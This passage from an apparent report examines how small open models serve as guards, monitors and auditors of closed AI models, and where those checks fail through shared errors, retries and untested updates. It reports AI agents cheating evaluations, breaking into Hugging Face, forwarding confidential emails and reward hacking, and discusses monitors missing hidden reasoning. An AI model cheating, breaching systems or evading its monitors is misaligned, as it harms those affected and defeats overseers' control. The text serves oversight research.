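Even an exact rate of misbehaviour for a prompt doesn't show how often users will encounter it, as Schwettmann acknowledges, because that also depends on how often people send similar prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of answers to a certain kind of question, and one message in 100,000 is of that kind. That makes one bad answer in 10 million messages, or 100 a day for a service that handles a billion messages a day. The auditor can measure the 1%, but usually only the provider has the traffic needed to estimate how common such questions are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem by using the highest probabilities of bad behaviour seen in a small set of queries to forecast the risk over a far larger number.

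### A mistake that the open model shares

One of Li and colleagues' rubrics concerns the belief that veins look blue because the blood in them has lost its oxygen. Blood without oxygen is dark red, and the blue appearance comes from the way skin scatters and absorbs light. Imagine that a closed model gets this wrong in a health quiz and that the open model used to audit it has learned the same mistake. (Current closed models probably get this one right, but a less famous error would behave in the same way.)

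Suppose a closed model chooses a wrong option and the open model makes the same mistake. If the operator uses the open model's probability as the confidence score for the closed model's answer, that score could be, say, 92%, and the system would release the wrong answer without sending it to a person.

The SAE would show entries for blood, veins and an instructional tone. An entry for false statements, if there is one, would probably stay inactive, since the open model processes the sentence like any other school science. Comparing several closed models wouldn't help if they all gave the same explanation, because the method relies on differences between answers.

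When an audit uses an investigator, the result depends heavily on the rubric. If somebody who knows the facts writes the false claim into the rubric, the investigator can search for prompts that elicit it, and the open model's own errors about the subject hardly matter. But if the rubric is only "the answer contains a factual error", a verifier that makes the same mistake as the closed model might give "yes" a probability of 3% for the false explanation and 90% for the true one. The rewards are then log 0.03, or about −3.5, and log 0.9, or about −0.1. Training would steer the investigator towards prompts that make the closed model answer correctly, and the audit would report those correct answers as errors.

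Something similar can happen with habits. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment with models that had one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. Researchers fed activations from these models into "oracles", models that describe activations in words. Each oracle missed the quirk of the model it was built on but caught the other. The experiment shows that a model can be a poor judge of a trait it has itself, though it is only suggestive for auditors that read text, because these oracles read activations.

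A physiology textbook would settle the question about veins. The operator could have people check a random sample of answers against sources like that. The sample should include answers with high confidence scores, because a mistake that both models share would score high. Using a second open model from another developer would be cheaper, but it helps only if that model hasn't learned the same mistake.

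## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight pairings, researchers can inspect the internals of one model, but they want to know how the whole system behaves. They learned most of what they know about the system by running it on test cases and counting the results, which would have worked just as well with a small closed model.

| Case | What people can inspect | What researchers measured | What stays unseen |
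|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge module | The passage and the model that wrote it | Accuracy with and without passages, and how often closed models adopt false ones | Why the closed model follows one passage and ignores another |
| Advisor | Every note, and the advisor's weights | Scores with and without advice | How the closed model used the note |
| Proxy-tuning | The exact shift for every token | Benchmark scores, mostly with open large models | The large model's probabilities on texts it hasn't received yet |
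| Guard | The policy, the score and the weights | Hits and false alarms on labelled texts | Harm that the guard can't recognise |
| Monitor | The score and the written rationale | Detection of staged misbehaviour | The agent's aims and any hidden reasoning |
| Weak teacher | Its labels and its mistakes | The student's accuracy where the answers are known | Which mistakes the student absorbed on harder questions |
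| Surrogate | Everything inside the surrogate | How well its explanations fit the closed model | The closed model's own mechanisms |
| Auditor | Its confidence scores and activations | How well it sorts right answers from wrong ones, and habits in the closed model's text | The closed model's activations, and mistakes that both models make |

The published numbers for guards and monitors mostly describe the small model alone, but the number of harmful answers that get through also depends on how often the closed model writes them. A guard that misses 10% of harmful answers lets one through in every 100,000 conversations if the closed model writes one in every 10,000, and one in every 1,000 if the closed model writes one in every 100.

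### Four links

Suppose a tax-software firm wants to claim that its advisor makes the combined system reliable. The claim has four links:

1. The small model does what the firm thinks it does. Here, its notes are sound.
2. Its output reaches the closed model or, for a guard, decides whether the answer goes out.
3. The closed model responds to it as expected.
4. All of this still holds on new inputs.

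Suppose 95% of the notes are sound, the code delivers every note, and the closed model acts on its note as intended for 90% of returns. The whole chain then works for 85% of returns if the two kinds of failure never fall on the same return, and for 90% if they overlap completely. The system may still get some of the returns right where the chain fails, because the closed model can often work out the tax unaided. Studying the advisor more closely could help remove the 5% of bad notes, but the chain would still fail on 10% of returns.

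| Case | 1. Small model | 2. Connection | 3. Closed model's response | 4. New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge module | Checkable, but some passages are false | Set by the code | Measured with planted false passages | Benchmarks |
| Advisor | Readable, but some reasons are invented | Set by the code | Measured only as a change in score | Few test cases, several closed models |
| Proxy-tuning | Exact | Exact, if the interface allows it | Exact for one token at a time | Benchmarks |
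| Guard | Measured | Set by the code | Not needed | Accuracy can fall sharply |
| Monitor | Measured on staged cases | Depends on who acts on the score | Not needed | New datasets, but staged ones |
| Weak teacher | Measured | Only through training | Measured where answers are known | Mixed results on new tasks |
| Surrogate | Open to any test | None | Predicted moderately well | Short answers, older models |
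| Auditor | Measured | Depends on the use | Testable with new prompts | Mostly multiple choice or open models |

The second link is the easiest to establish because the operator wrote the code. It can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a long prompt pushing the note past the length limit.

The experiments with false passages give the third link its best support. Advisor studies mostly report a net change in score, which combines the effects of good advice, the closed model following advice, and lucky second attempts. Guards don't need this link because they work regardless of why the closed model wrote a harmful answer, which is a large part of their appeal.

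The fourth link is weak in every row, as Young's tests of guards on new prompts show most clearly. Inspecting the small model can help. For example, an operator who finds that a guard reacts mainly to the word "kill" can predict trouble with questions about killing a computer process before any customer asks one. But this predicts only the small model's behavior. With an advisor or a surrogate, the operator still doesn't know how the closed model will respond to new inputs.

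### Gates and advice

A guard that can block an answer is a gate, meaning the code enforces its verdict. A borrowed confidence score is also a gate if the code sends every low-scoring answer to a person. Nothing enforces a knowledge passage or an advisor's note.

This matters when the provider replaces the closed model. The statement "No answer that scored above 0.5 reached a user" would still be true, but no comparable statement about advice would be.

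A gate is only as good as the code around it, however. Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful answers, and the code asks the closed model for another answer whenever the guard blocks one. If a certain prompt always leads to a harmful answer, and the guard's misses are independent, the chance that one gets through in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

A retry that seemed helpful to the user has quadrupled the miss rate. Operators also have to decide what happens when the guard crashes or takes too long. If the code releases the answer in those cases, many answers can go out unchecked when traffic is heavy.

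Timing also matters with agents. A monitor that reads only finished records could not have stopped the agent that forwarded confidential emails, because the emails had already been sent by the time the record was complete. To block such actions, the monitor would have to score each one before the agent carries it out, using only the record up to that point.

Proxy-tuning is in between. An ordinary shift makes a token less likely without ruling it out. The operator could block a token completely by setting its probability to zero, but the large model could still express the same idea in other words.

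An operator can also put a gate after the advice. In the three-step design, the code could compare the final answer with the closed model's draft and send a person every return where the two differ. If the advice repairs 44 of 200 returns and breaks 20, the reviewer gets at least 64 returns, including all 20 that the advice broke. That is a lot to review, but far less than all 200.

Developers combine the two approaches as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both safeguards that block and monitoring among its defences.

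### Errors that both models make

Adding a second check to a guard helps only if it catches harmful answers that the guard misses. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful answers get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same answers, 10% still get through.

To see where real models fall between these extremes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency:

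k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent, so k is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For the two checks, the expected agreement on harmful answers is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If both miss the same 5% and each misses another 5% alone, they agree on 90%, and k is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

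When both checks have the same miss rate m, the formula rearranges to

share that both miss = m² + k × m × (1 − m)

When m is 10%, even a weak correlation (k = 0.1) almost doubles the share of harmful answers that get past both checks, from 1% to 1.9%.

Goel and colleagues propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which changes error consistency in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give each option. If a closed model doesn't return probabilities, the tester can assign 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others, so access to its text output is enough for multiple-choice questions.

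The researchers used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine open models marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with 7 to 27 billion weights, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones.

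A judge that has learned the same wrong answer will mark it as correct, as in the blue veins example, so the effect needn't be favouritism. But it was strongest in models of the size an outside auditor is most likely to run.

Similar errors also limit what a strong model can learn from a weak one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the student gained more when its mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy between the two models. A weak teacher can also supply knowledge that the student lacks. On questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Students could therefore in principle exceed the "ceiling" in the formula for the performance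 gap recovered, which is their accuracy after training on true labels. That accuracy averaged 86.3%, while perfectly combining what the students learned from true labels with what the teachers knew would have given 89.2%.

The most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. The study sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

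Some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, those questions make up 4% of the errors of a model that gets half the test wrong, but 20% of the errors of one that gets a tenth wrong, and good models will tend to be marked wrong for giving the same answer. The comparison also pairs models of similar accuracy, so it provides little evidence about a 3-billion-weight guard and a frontier model. Many of such a guard's weaknesses will differ from the closed model's. The trend matters more for an operator who plans to replace a small checker with a much stronger one.

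An open model that makes the same errors as the closed model is more useful as a surrogate but less useful as a checker. The comparisons with Qwen 2.5-14B showed that a surrogate that gets a question right is a poor guide to why the closed model got it wrong. The open model that behaves most like the closed one is the best available surrogate but probably a poor independent check, so the two jobs call for different models.

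Operators can measure the overlap. If two checks each miss 20 of 200 known harmful answers, both would miss about two of the same answers if their misses were independent. If the operator counts nine, k is about 0.39, and the combined miss rate is 4.5% instead of 1%. The earlier estimate that a closed model's ratings could find 8 of a guard's 10 misses depends on the same assumption and needs the same test.

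### Changes behind the interface

A test of the third link applies to only one closed model, and an update to that model can make the operator's figure for its response wrong. For example, the knowledge module produced false passages 6% of the time, and the closed model adopted 95% of them. If an update cut that adoption rate to 60%, the module would cause fewer errors, but the closed model would probably also ignore more of the correct passages. The old accuracy figure would no longer apply, and the operator couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

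Some changes to closed models are public, such as the retirement of a Gemini version, but customers can't confirm the rest. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that a provider could send a request to a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the reply on the server, and the text would still look competent. Outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

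One defence is to ask a fixed set of questions regularly. Suppose an operator asks 200 questions twice on the same day and 10 answers change, because the model picks its words partly at random. If 30 answers differ from the originals a month later, something has almost certainly changed, even if the model still gets 160 right. Comparing individual answers is much more sensitive than comparing scores, because a fall from 160 to 155 could easily be luck. Goel and colleagues note that output-based measures work on models behind an API, and cite earlier work that used such comparisons to find side effects of updates.

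This catches a wholesale replacement but not much else. If the provider sends 2% of requests to a cheaper model, only about four of the 200 questions will go there, and four odd answers would be indistinguishable from the usual variation. The comparison also doesn't show whether a change matters for the operator's own task. To find that out, the operator would still have to rerun the test of the combined system on the new model.

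Cryptography could give a firmer answer. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. The company's prototype, FlashProve, does this without revealing the weights. Pogorelec gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.
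- The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, plus a proof for each request. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB.
- Checking that proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

No provider will multiply its computation by 72 to prove every reply, but spot checks might be affordable. Customers could request proof of one reply in 1,000, chosen after they receive it and in a way the provider can't predict. This would add about 7% to the computation. A provider that sent 5% of requests to a cheaper model would have less than a 1% chance of passing 100 random checks.

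Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. A valid proof also shows only that the model is the same one as before, which lets an operator keep relying on an earlier test but doesn't replace that test.

### What direct access adds

A developer can probe the activations of the model that is doing the work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal traffic in layers. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes. Above it are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. An outsider can't read a closed model's activations, so outside monitoring has to start at layer 1.

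Layer 0 is a real advantage because these activations come from the model that wrote the text, not from an open model that reads it afterwards. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is an example of what a developer might find. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) and built probes that detect it in real time. The signal is enough to catch cheating, but it doesn't have to mean that the model knows it is cheating, as the title claims.

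Probes also need little compute, so they are a natural first filter. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems in which a language model examines what the probes flag. Anthropic's probes read all of the model's layers and classify the question together with the answer, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and classify only the input. Both systems are meant to detect misuse by customers, and neither addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade its probes. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time whatever the method, so misses evidently still need to be counted even with full access to the activations.

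Outsiders have to take a developer's word for all this unless someone independent can check. Until recently, independent testers worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave some outside testers access to raw chains of thought or to model versions with fewer safeguards, and that it reviewed and approved what they published. Excerpts from its contracts show that testers needed written approval before publishing and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential.

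METR has since gained wider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could state that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to read that material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs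 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Those redactions mattered within weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research may be an unusually sensitive subject, so an assessment of a monitor's miss rate, for example, might lose much less to redaction. Still, readers have METR's judgment and a list of what is missing, but can't check most of the reasoning.

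OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment, within an agreed scope. The rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes, publication and periods for responsible disclosure.

Shared errors are also a problem for people with access, because they are given more than they can read and have to rely on AI to read some of it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, that included their raw chains of thought, as well as 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly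 $400,000 on having AI do much of the reading. The investigators used so much computation that OpenAI had to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, so OpenAI's models apparently did at least some of the reading about OpenAI's agents. METR was unsure how far to trust the results. Given what Goel and colleagues found about judges, it would make sense to have another developer's model, perhaps an open one, reread a sample.

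### Outside checks or inside access

The main argument for using small open models as independent checks is that anyone can run them. A hospital can use a guard model to screen GPT-6 Astra's outputs, count the false alarms and publish all the results without an agreement with OpenAI. A rival can then download the same guard and repeat the count. Very few outsiders can repeat a test that requires working inside Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

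Embedded assessors also study the developer's models and safeguards. The six people at Anthropic will not examine how the hospital's own combination of advisor, closed model and guard handles its patients' questions, which is what the hospital needs to know.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the opposing case that auditors who can only query a model miss a great deal. With the weights and activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Documents about how the developer trained and tested the model help them decide where to look. A small open model can make an auditor's queries to the closed model cheaper or better aimed, but it doesn't provide the closed model's weights, activations or documentation.

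This argument seems right when the question is whether a closed model is hiding something. A monitor that sees only actions can catch a lie that the record of those actions contradicts, but it has no evidence about reasoning that leaves no trace in the record. Access adds less when the question is whether a particular combined system gives acceptable answers to ordinary questions, because running a representative sample of questions measures that directly.

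Access doesn't secure the fourth link either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a section on whether test results carry over to real use and on models that recognise when they are being tested. Both remain concerns for OpenAI even though it has all the weights.

The two approaches could also support each other. Outsiders can't measure how closely an open surrogate's internal signals match those of a current closed model, because that takes activations from both. An embedded assessor could run the comparison on site. The result would be a few r² values, which would reveal little of use to a competitor. From them, thousands of people who study open models would learn how much of their work applies to the closed one.
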